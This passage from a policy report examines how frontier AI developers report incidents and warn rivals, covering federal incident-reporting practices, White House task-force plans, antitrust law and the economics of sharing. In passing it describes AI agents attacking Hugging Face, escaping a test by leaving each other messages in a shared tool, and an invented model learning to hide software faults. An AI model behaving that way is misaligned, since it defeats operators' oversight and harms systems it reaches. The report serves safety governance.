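The federal practices use a much lower threshold. The National Law Review gives their definition of a control incident: one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which an operator limits a task or ensures human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A near miss is a close call in which no incident followed, although one was imminent or "reasonably foreseeable". (The documents say "super intelligence" where most people say AI, because President Trump has told agencies to use that term.)

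This definition does not require injury or catastrophic risk, so the attack on Hugging Face fits it easily. Alder's model might fit too, because hiding software faults weakens human oversight. However, Alder's lawyers could argue that the reward amounted to an instruction to hide them.

The practices could move information between companies in several ways. Under them, an operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, even those that were not the final target. It should share lessons with other companies that helped build and test the model, such as evaluators and infrastructure providers. It should also voluntarily send NIST and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did and why. The final practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to tell the public "as early as feasible"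 where appropriate.

A rival might therefore hear of an incident through a shared supplier, as Irregular's customers did in July, or from a public statement. The reporting practices do not require NIST or the NSA to turn what they receive into warnings. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a community of interest on AI incidents, whose members would exchange lessons, and that it will examine what AI companies need from information sharing. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. A regular bulletin from that group, with a test attached to each lesson, would be a modest start on passing on what developers report.

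The practices may also gain force without a new law. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. That might encourage developers to report near misses, but it would probably do less to make the agencies pass the reports on.

### The White House's unfinished reporting process

The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced a duty to report incidents before it had a process for reporting them. In October it said that all AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy incidents, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which relays an Axios report. The statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The task force warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted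 by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

About a week later its head, Jay Clayton, cited Anthropic's visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If mandatory reporting was still under consideration, the earlier statement was probably a demand backed by political pressure, not a settled legal duty. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due around February 2027.

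Emil Michael, a senior defence official and the task force's vice chair, is designing the process. On 12 November he told its members about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Officials at the same meeting favoured incentives over threats. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that they urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief is for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The two accounts differ on which companies would get relief, so it is unclear whether a developer reporting its own agents' misconduct would benefit.

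On 3 December, the White House set milestones for its accord with developers. CNA's list of those milestones does not include an incident-reporting process, and the administration has not announced a way to share the lessons of one developer's incident with the others.

### Noise, defensive reports and scarce staff

Critics of compulsory reporting worry that a regulator would drown in trivial reports. This is a serious problem for near misses, because "reasonably foreseeable" could cover a great many events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face attack. If an agent tried a forbidden action in just 1 per cent of them and a filter stopped it, that would make about 1,410 near misses from one company's tests. (The 1 per cent is invented.)

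A regulator could ask for individual reports only when an agent got past all but the last safeguard or behaved in a new way, and collect counts of other cases every three months. California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Wei and Heim consider voluntary channels alongside compulsory thresholds, and a voluntary channel could take cases where a developer is unsure whether a report is required.

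Defensive reports are harder to prevent. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review's article on the federal practices already suggests that companies have counsel direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That might keep an engineer's honest analysis from ever reaching a regulator.

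Kara's recommendations on preserved data and independent investigations are a partial answer. A company can word a narrative cautiously, but it has much less room to shape complete logs. However, while the logs would show that Alder's model hid faults, they probably would not show that it had learned to do so from the reward. Engineers would be less willing to say so if their employer faced a lawsuit.

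A regulator also needs people who can understand the reports. California's emergency office mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and staff losses have weakened CISA. An agency without AI engineers could forward a company's account, but it couldn't easily reproduce the fault or write a test for other developers. Kolt and colleagues list government resourcing among the mechanisms that would make reports more useful. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same. The NIST centre behind the October practices would be a sensible place to start because, according to ExecutiveGov, it has experience running secure tests of frontier models.

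The remaining objection is that compulsory reporting would discourage voluntary disclosure, but aviation has kept both for 50 years. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes AI developers informally briefing government agencies about new capabilities or preliminary findings from their own tests. A company would have good reason to stop doing this if each conversation could trigger a legal reporting deadline. In aviation, however, airlines and manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, while pilots voluntarily report smaller mistakes to NASA. Nuclear plants likewise report to the NRC and share lessons through the industry's own institute.

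Keeping the two channels separate lets a company withhold many dangerous findings, including some of the earliest and most useful warnings, if compulsory reports cover only defined incidents and near misses. But requiring companies to report every worrying result may lead them to run fewer tests that could produce one. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of what an agent did, including in training and internal use, and to keep sharing voluntary for findings about what a model might be able to do.

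### Evidence that would settle the question

The number of reports would be a poor measure of safety. It might rise after a new law because companies were looking harder, or fall because their lawyers were reading the definitions more narrowly. A regulator could learn much more by recording, for each warning, how many developers ran the recommended test, how many found the same fault, and how long they took to fix it. After the directive on the 737, for example, the public knew within three days that two airlines had found loose parts.

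In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took only three days after OpenAI's public statement to find its own incidents. Having a regulator pass on compulsory reports would improve on this baseline if developers that had not been paying attention started checking as quickly, or if they found faults that a press statement would not have led them to look for. An outside evaluator could then test each company's next model to see whether the fix had lasted.

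Statistical proof that compulsory redistribution works is unlikely, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The study of the chemical industry's safety programme had data on nearly 3,000 plants. The evidence would have to come from a few well-documented cases in which one developer filed a report, the regulator notified the others, and one of them found and fixed a fault because of the notice. If a regulator sent out ten good notices and no recipient found anything, the case for compulsory redistribution would look much weaker. California's first annual report under SB 53 is due in January 2027, but the law does not require the state to find out what other developers did with a warning.

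## Whether competition law stands in the way

Competition law hardly affects compulsory reports to a regulator, because a developer that files one makes no agreement with its rivals. Developers that warn each other directly face more legal risk, because courts and regulators are suspicious of private talks between competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the issue publicly on 12 September 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as waivers of antitrust restrictions.

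Amodei's request covered much more than warnings. The lawyer Evan Miller (2026) describes it as a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI. Telling a rival about a fault is a much smaller step, and the law treats it differently.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Read literally, it would ban most contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means courts will not consider justifications for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers and, in most cases, limit output. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking how much they harm competition and whether they also improve it.

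A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, and deliberate price-fixing is a crime. But a company violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act only by agreeing with someone else. OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to pause some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it made the decision alone.

Exchanging information can break the law if it helps competitors avoid competing. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had offered a particular customer. Although they had not agreed to charge the same price, the Supreme Court found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange had kept prices stable.

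*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) involved plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check prices. The Supreme Court explained that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can even help it, and that judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. A federal appeals court applied this approach in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), when it allowed a lawsuit to proceed against 14 oil companies that had pooled details of their employees' pay. The appeals court asked how recent and specific the details were, and whether the employees could see them too.

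AI developers would do badly on most of these points, because there are only a few developers and a useful warning is recent, specific and secret. Their best defence is that the information concerns safety rather than prices. A company that knows its rival's prices can raise its own with less risk, but knowing how the rival's agents escaped from a test doesn't help it do that.

Companies can't justify an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden engineers to compete on price for design work. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument for a joint slowdown by AI developers is close to the society's.

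### The carmakers who shared their pollution research

American carmakers began joint research on smog in the 1950s and agreed in 1955 to share the resulting patents free of charge. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of using this cooperation to ensure that no company installed pollution controls before the others.

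According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed to wait until their 1963 models to fit one device nationwide, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. They also agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers met the requirement for 1966 after all.

The companies settled later that year without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential research.

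Sharing the patents may well have spread good ideas, but it also removed much of the reward for being first. The danger for AI would be developers agreeing that nobody needs to fix a common fault until next year. A scheme that shares tests and information about faults, but lets each company decide when to act, avoids most of this problem.

In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. Restricting technical progress was enough to break competition law, even though the companies had not fixed prices. The Commission also told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

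EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they are necessary to produce a benefit that consumers share, and if enough competition remains. Safety might justify an agreement more easily under this exception than under American law. But an American waiver would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales.

### The protection that already exists

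US companies have several ways to reduce the risk, though none was designed for AI.

| Protection | What it offers | Main limit for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity | The federal agencies' view that sharing technical details of threats is unlikely to break the law | Does not settle questions about models' abilities or release dates |
| Business review letter from the Justice Department, or advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An answer about one specific plan | Often takes months, and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs |
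| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and ordinary instead of triple damages if the partners notify the agencies | Suits a formal joint project better than an urgent call |
| 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors | A general account of lawful joint work | Withdrawn in December 2024 |

The 2014 statement is the most useful of these for warnings. The agencies wrote it because lawyers had been advising companies not to share threat information with competitors. The agencies reasoned that technical details, such as the digital signature of a malicious program, are very different from prices and business plans. Congress turned much of this view into law the following year, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

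A business review letter could apply the same reasoning to AI. In 2000 the Justice Department issued one for a planned exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies, and the agencies relied on it in their 2014 statement. The process can also be faster than usual. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer questions about health-related cooperation within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

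The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines partly because the guidelines did not address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence" (quoted in Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). The withdrawal left AI developers with even less guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said the previous administration acted out of "spite and resentment". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one months later. The withdrawal matters less to the largest developers than it might seem, because the guidelines' main safety zone covered only collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market.

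In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering an update to the 2014 statement. He offered to meet any leading lab with a concern but said none had asked, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Perfil as *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The update had probably not appeared by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

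### The case for an exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that companies can be too cautious about sharing information even when the law allows it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this case in detail. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised on a bill to create an exemption.

A researcher might find a weakness that probably affects other companies' models. Whether she can legally share it depends on the facts of each exchange, so her company's lawyers can't give her general permission to call her counterparts at those companies. A busy researcher may not think it worth asking each time, and a start-up may have no antitrust lawyer to ask. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to detect companies that copy their models, and had not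 discussed how to counter them at all.

New guidance would help, but the authors point out that it would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. They also want companies to be able to coordinate their actions as well as share information. A developer might limit a powerful new model to trusted partners so that Chinese companies could not copy it. This would achieve little if a rival released a comparable model to everyone, so the developers would need to coordinate, and a court might treat that as an illegal limit on output. Similarly, a company might want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model before release but fear losing customers to a faster competitor.

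Individual good intentions may not solve this collective problem. But the examples about release dates support an exemption from competition law for joint delays, and do little to show that companies need one to warn each other.

### The case against an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also says existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous products. Mondaq reports that Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He suspects the leading companies would use both to keep competitors out.

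Infocom reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere likewise objects to the leading labs setting the rules. A company that helps decide how safe a model must be also influences when its competitors can release theirs. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

This worry has precedent. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. When a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed. Plastic's fire risk was at least arguable, so it gave the companies a good cover for protecting their sales. In 1988, the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of them stand.

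OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the companies did not need an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The critics are most persuasive about agreements to slow development, which could protect the leading developers' profits as well as the public. Kanter is probably right that sharing warnings is already legal, but his argument doesn't help a researcher whose lawyers still forbid it. If he is right, Congress would lose little by confirming it in law. The sensible compromise would explicitly protect warnings and leave joint delays for a separate decision.

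### The attempt to change the law

Congress has been considering a proposal that combines the two. Representative Bob Latta offered an early version for the annual defence bill in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted their own amendment in July (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It apparently did not survive the negotiations.

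On 23 July the sponsors also introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

The bill covers six kinds of risk, including foreign theft of models, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and a serious loss of human control over AI. Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In either case, no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they did could serve a purpose other than reducing the risk. If sued, the companies would have to prove this.

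The proposal's text requires companies to notify the department only about joint delays and limits, and they need not wait for approval. The sponsors present the proposal as narrow, and the one-page summary, Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), states that companies must give notice before any coordinated action. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a smaller developer might never learn what the leading developers had agreed. The text states that sharing information does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for joint delays. The requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose should stop the worst abuses, but only after someone has discovered them and sued.

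The July bill protects agreements to coordinate delays, while the June amendment protected only exchanges of information about such delays. The July bill also drops the FTC from the list of agencies that companies must notify.

The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from Google and from "Gale Slater" of American Compass. She is apparently Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until early 2026. If so, at least one recent enforcer sees a need for new legislation. Still, only one of the experts the Chamber of Commerce quotes was open to an exemption.

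### Four messages between Alder and Birch

The invented developers Alder and Birch can show where the legal risk begins.

If Alder sends Birch a jailbreak that makes models explain how to attack a power station's computers, a court would very probably allow it. The prompt closely resembles the technical information in the 2014 statement, and Birch learns nothing about Alder's business. Alder can also tell Birch that it has blocked a suspicious account and let Birch decide for itself what to do. The risk rises if the two companies agree not to serve the customer, because that could be an illegal boycott. This distinction may explain why the Forum's members had discussed how to detect copying but not how to counter it.

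In an incident report, Alder tells Birch that its agents escaped from a test by leaving one another messages in a shared tool. Describing what the agents did and how to search for similar behaviour should also be safe. The danger is that an engineer might add that Alder has stopped training until March, that a large customer has complained, or that the repair will make the next model more expensive to run. These details concern output, customers and costs, and Birch doesn't need them to check its own agents. Alder's note about a reward that teaches models to hide faults is more commercially sensitive, but giving away a trade secret is not in itself an antitrust offence.

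Suppose Alder discovers that its next model can break into well-protected systems without help. Warning its competitor Birch would help Birch prepare, but it would also hint at how advanced Alder's product is and perhaps when it will go on sale. If both companies then slow down, a plaintiff could present the message as evidence of a secret agreement. Similar decisions alone do not prove a conspiracy, but a private exchange just before them makes one easier to allege.

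The companies could reduce this risk by limiting what they send and who receives it. Alder could describe the ability and the test for it, but leave out the model's name, release date and performance on other tasks. It could send the message to Birch's security staff, who would not pass it to the people planning Birch's products. Birch should also record its own reasons for any delay. These precautions would probably make the exchange lawful, though no court seems to have considered one like it.

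**A joint decision to delay release.** Alder and Birch agree to hold back their new models for three months while they improve their safeguards. This is an agreement between competitors to limit output, so a court might condemn it without considering the safety benefits. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to show that the delay improved competition, because the engineers' case prevents them from arguing that competition was too dangerous. They might argue that customers want safer products and that neither company could provide them alone. That defence would be risky, because each company could have delayed its own model.

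Alder and Birch could instead lawfully and jointly ask the government for a compulsory three-month testing period, since competitors can generally lobby together, even for rules that limit competition. If the government imposed one, they would not need an agreement with each other.

### Legal risk and lawyers' caution

For the first two messages, caution is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. The Just Security article cites no lawsuits over safety warnings, though it would have every reason to mention them. It relies instead on what companies and their employees say about their lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no exemption from competition law when they tested each other's models in 2025, and neither did Irregular when, by its own account, it warned several competing labs in July 2026.

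The caution is still understandable. A company lawyer gets little credit for approving a useful warning, but may have to explain an exchange for years if it ends in court. Officials have also sent mixed signals. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was asked about the labs' cooperation against copying and replied that it was something "we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

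Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse not to share. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The labs' failure to request a meeting with Woodward suggests that legal uncertainty about ordinary warnings was not their most urgent problem. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, rather than about ordinary warnings.

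### A letter or ruling that would settle the matter

The Frontier Model Forum could test whether antitrust law is the obstacle by asking the US Department of Justice for a business review letter. The forum would describe the exchange it wants to run, including an example of each of the first three messages, the details that members must leave out and the staff who may receive them. A favourable answer would not bind a court, but it would give every member's lawyers something to rely on. If members then sent many more warnings about their own models, antitrust law had been holding them back, but if they sent no more than before, the main obstacle was something else. A refusal would also be informative, because the department would have to explain which part of the exchange it considered illegal.

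An updated policy statement would reach companies outside the Forum. It should cover a model's own misbehaviour as well as outside attacks, and explain how a developer can describe an unreleased model's abilities without revealing its commercial plans.

Neither would settle the question of joint delays. A court would have to decide whether companies can defend such an agreement on safety grounds despite the engineers' case. A ruling could take years, and the companies would first have to risk making the agreement. Congress could answer the question sooner by passing or rejecting that part of the bill, without delaying warnings until it decides.

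## Whether rivals have reason to warn each other

A company that is legally free to warn its rivals may still decide that silence is more profitable. Economists first modelled this choice for companies deciding whether to share information about hacking, and have more recently studied rivals racing to build a dangerous technology. They reach different conclusions about how much companies will share, largely because they make different assumptions about how one company's accident affects another.

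### When a warning pays

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, finds a fault that its competitor Birch probably has too. If Alder considers only its own profits, it gains from warning Birch when:

Alder's share of the harm from an accident at Birch × the total harm × the fall in the accident's probability > the loss of lead, reputation and legal safety

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, Alder and Birch are competing AI developers. An accident at Birch would do $10 billion of damage, and 30 per cent of it ($3 billion) would fall on Alder, through tighter regulation and customers' loss of trust in AI. A warning from Alder would cut the chance of the accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. This would reduce Alder's expected loss by $90 million, so Alder has a financial reason to warn Birch only if doing so costs less than that.

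| | Without legal protection | With legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of lead | $30 million | $30 million |
| Loss of reputation | $20 million | $20 million |
| Legal exposure | $90 million | $10 million |
| Total cost | $140 million | $60 million |
| Gain from a safer rival | $90 million | $90 million |
| Result for Alder | Loses $50 million | Gains $30 million |

Without protection Alder stays silent, although the warning would prevent $300 million of expected harm. Alder ignores the $210 million that would fall on Birch, its customers and the public. (Alder's staff might send the warning anyway because they thought it was right, which the calculation leaves out.)

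Alder's share of the harm is the hardest figure to estimate. Unlike a nuclear utility, an AI developer may win customers when a rival has an accident. If those customers were worth more than the $3 billion of harm, Alder would profit from the accident.

The gain also depends on Birch acting on the warning. If Birch is only 50% likely to do so, the expected gain falls to $45 million, and the warning no longer pays even with legal protection. But if Birch and a third developer with the same fault would both act on the warning, the gain doubles from $90 million to $180 million. Alder's legal exposure and loss of reputation need not grow much, so even if its loss of lead doubled, the total cost would be $170 million. Alder would then gain from warning both companies even without legal protection.

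### The case for expecting free-riding

Alder can read Birch's warnings even if it sends none of its own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) works out what happens when companies use others' information without sharing their own.

In one model, two firms spend money to prevent break-ins. A firm's risk falls as it spends more and as the other firm shares more of its security work, though each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Each firm chooses the level of spending that minimises the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a break-in.

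In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of security work shared by a rival protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 million on security without sharing, and an outside body makes both share half of their work. Each then cuts its spending to $6.67 million and gets $3.33 million worth of help from the other, so both are as secure as before while spending a third less.

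In other versions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one example, the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent because the firm cuts its own security spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm is still better off, since it saves more than it loses from the extra risk.

If the firms can choose how much to share, however, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. When Alder tells Birch more, Birch spends less on finding faults itself, and then has less to tell Alder. Alder gains nothing to offset this, because Gordon and colleagues assumed that a break-in at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. They recognised that a firm might gain from a break-in at its rival, but left this out to show that sharing can fail without it.

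The same assumption also leaves out any harm that spreads from one firm to another, so Alder's share of the harm in the inequality above is zero. This makes the result less convincing for AI developers, which face many of the same regulators and the same public.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, while paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under ideal sharing. If the exchange charged Alder for all $10 billion of the harm from Birch's accident, Alder's expected gain from the warning would rise to $300 million, well above the cost. But the exchange would have to verify every loss and know how likely accidents would be under ideal sharing, and nobody can reliably estimate that likelihood for frontier AI. The economists also warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

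### Whether sharing replaces a company's own safety work

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its break-ins leaks. But customers trust a firm more when they know a competitor is helping it prevent break-ins, so sharing also increases demand for the competitor's product.

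A firm can gain from sharing information even when doing so helps a competitor sell more. The competitor responds to higher demand by raising its price, which allows the first firm to raise its own. This relief from price competition benefits firms most when their products are close substitutes, so the model predicts more sharing in more competitive industries. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both, provided that a firm's investment doesn't take too many customers from its competitor.

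The two models therefore give opposite results for security spending. In Gordon and colleagues' model, shared information replaces some of a firm's own work, so the firm spends less. In Gal-Or and Ghose's, sharing brings in customers, which makes further investment in security more profitable. If sharing reduces demand instead, neither firm shares anything. Their result also weakens if security costs rise with sales, because shared information then lowers the competitor's costs and encourages it to cut prices. Even in the favourable case, firms share less than would maximise their combined profits.

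The effect on customers is probably weak for AI at present, because they can hardly reward cooperation they know so little about.

A developer that receives a finished repair or a ready-made set of test questions can use it instead of making its own. But news of an incident often seems to create work for the recipient, as OpenAI's statement in July did for Anthropic. Although this is only one case, it suggests that the free-riding model describes shared defences better than it describes warnings.

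### What the theory of clubs implies

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan studied goods that a group can share while excluding outsiders. They fall between private goods, which are best used by one person or family, and public goods, which everyone can share. Essential Scholars (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. Adding members lowers the cost for each, but more members need a larger pool, which costs more to build and maintain. Buchanan worked out the best number of members and pool size together.

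An exchange of warnings resembles a club because it can exclude outsiders and because many companies can read a warning without using it up. A larger membership increases the risk of leaks rather than causing crowding. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a message (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and 64 per cent with 50. A leak matters a great deal if the message contains a working jailbreak, but hardly at all if it advises companies to check whether test machines are connected to the internet. The best number of recipients therefore depends on the message, and an exchange that sends everything to the same members will share some messages too widely and others not widely enough.

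Clubs can also charge each member a different price, which was one of Buchanan's aims, according to *Retrospectives*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. A large developer could pay most of the cost of the staff who check and circulate warnings, while a start-up paid almost nothing. But refunding fees to companies that contribute would probably not make them much more candid. Alder would need at least $50 million to make the unprotected warning worthwhile, more than 16 times the Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Reducing legal exposure looks like a much cheaper way to change Alder's decision.

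The comparison with a swimming pool fails for exclusion because a developer that withholds a warning may suffer from its rival's accident, whereas a pool loses nothing by turning away someone who hasn't paid. With legal protection, Alder would give up $30 million by leaving Birch out. Birch can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe a threat of exclusion. A club also chooses its size to suit its members, but much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the club.

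### Rules that reward contributors

Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute warnings should receive them. This would give Alder another reason to send its own, since it could lose access to other developers' warnings if it stayed silent. In the unprotected example, the expected loss from missing those warnings would have to exceed $50 million for Alder to gain by sending its own. The rule could easily fail, since Alder could send a few trivial jailbreaks and withhold the serious fault. It could also shut out a small developer that has found nothing yet.

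A better rule might require members to run tests rather than report new discoveries. Each member would run every recommended test on its own models and return the result, even if it found nothing. Any company with a model to test could do this, and an auditor could check that it had. The rule would not force Alder to reveal its own discovery, but it would stop members from reading warnings without doing anything in return.

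Tiered access can make the threat of exclusion more believable. Every developer would receive the basic warning, and contributors would also get transcripts, larger sets of test questions and help from the sender's engineers. Withholding these extras endangers the sender much less than withholding the warning would. But the sender may make the basic warning so vague that only contributors can use it, leaving smaller developers no safer. They could also complain, with some justification, that the leading companies had turned safety information into a commercial advantage.

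Theory gives some support for starting with a small group. Gal-Or and Ghose found that two firms share and invest more when one commits first, knowing this will encourage the other to follow. Anthropic's disclosure soon after OpenAI's in July fits this pattern, but Google's long silence does not. The first company's commitment also has to be visible, which is difficult inside a confidential exchange. Another risk is that if the founders write the rules, they may favor themselves.

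An exchange could also rate its members' contributions, much as INPO grades nuclear plants. If it counted the serious faults each member reported, the company that looked hardest for faults might seem the most dangerous. A useful rating would compare the faults a company had found with those it had shared, which would require someone to have access to the company's internal records.

Expulsion is the harshest penalty and probably the least useful. Expelling one of the Forum's six members would remove a sixth of its possible sources, and a company that trains powerful models would no longer receive warnings. Suspending a member's access to the extras would do less damage, so the other members would be more willing to do it.

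### When a warning makes rivals race harder

A warning can also increase danger. If a warning reveals to Birch that Alder's next model has a powerful new ability, Birch might cut its safety tests to catch up.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has some research capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with the better performance is more likely to win and use the technology. The less performance the winner gave up for safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

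The outcome depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the main illustration, capability runs from 0 to 1.44. By the model's formula, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20.

When both states' capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the illustration, which assumes very hostile rivals, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

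Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, secrecy led the United States to believe that it was far behind, so it built missiles rapidly. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

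For AI, the objection is strongest if a small lead could decide the race and the warning reveals that the companies are closer than they thought. Developers already learn a lot about one another from released models and published test scores. New models appear every few months, so a small lead in today's products is unlikely to settle the race. But a company may expect the first AI that can do most AI research to give its owner a lasting lead, in which case it will behave as though the race is decisive, whether or not that is true.

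The states in the model gain information about their capabilities, but many warnings between AI developers would reveal very little about capabilities. For example, a rival that learns that Anthropic's model submitted unfinished visa applications does not learn how close its own capabilities are to Anthropic's. The objection therefore applies mainly to findings about what an unreleased model can do.

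Even a wide gap may not be safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe development to falling behind, so learning that a rival is far ahead could also lead a company to cut corners. In the earlier example, suppose Alder's warning removes three percentage points of risk from Birch but makes Birch race harder, which adds one. Alder's gain falls to $60 million, so with legal protection the warning only breaks even.

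### The danger of secrecy and the reply about methods

Keeping capabilities secret can make a race worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can hold back without a government forcing them to.

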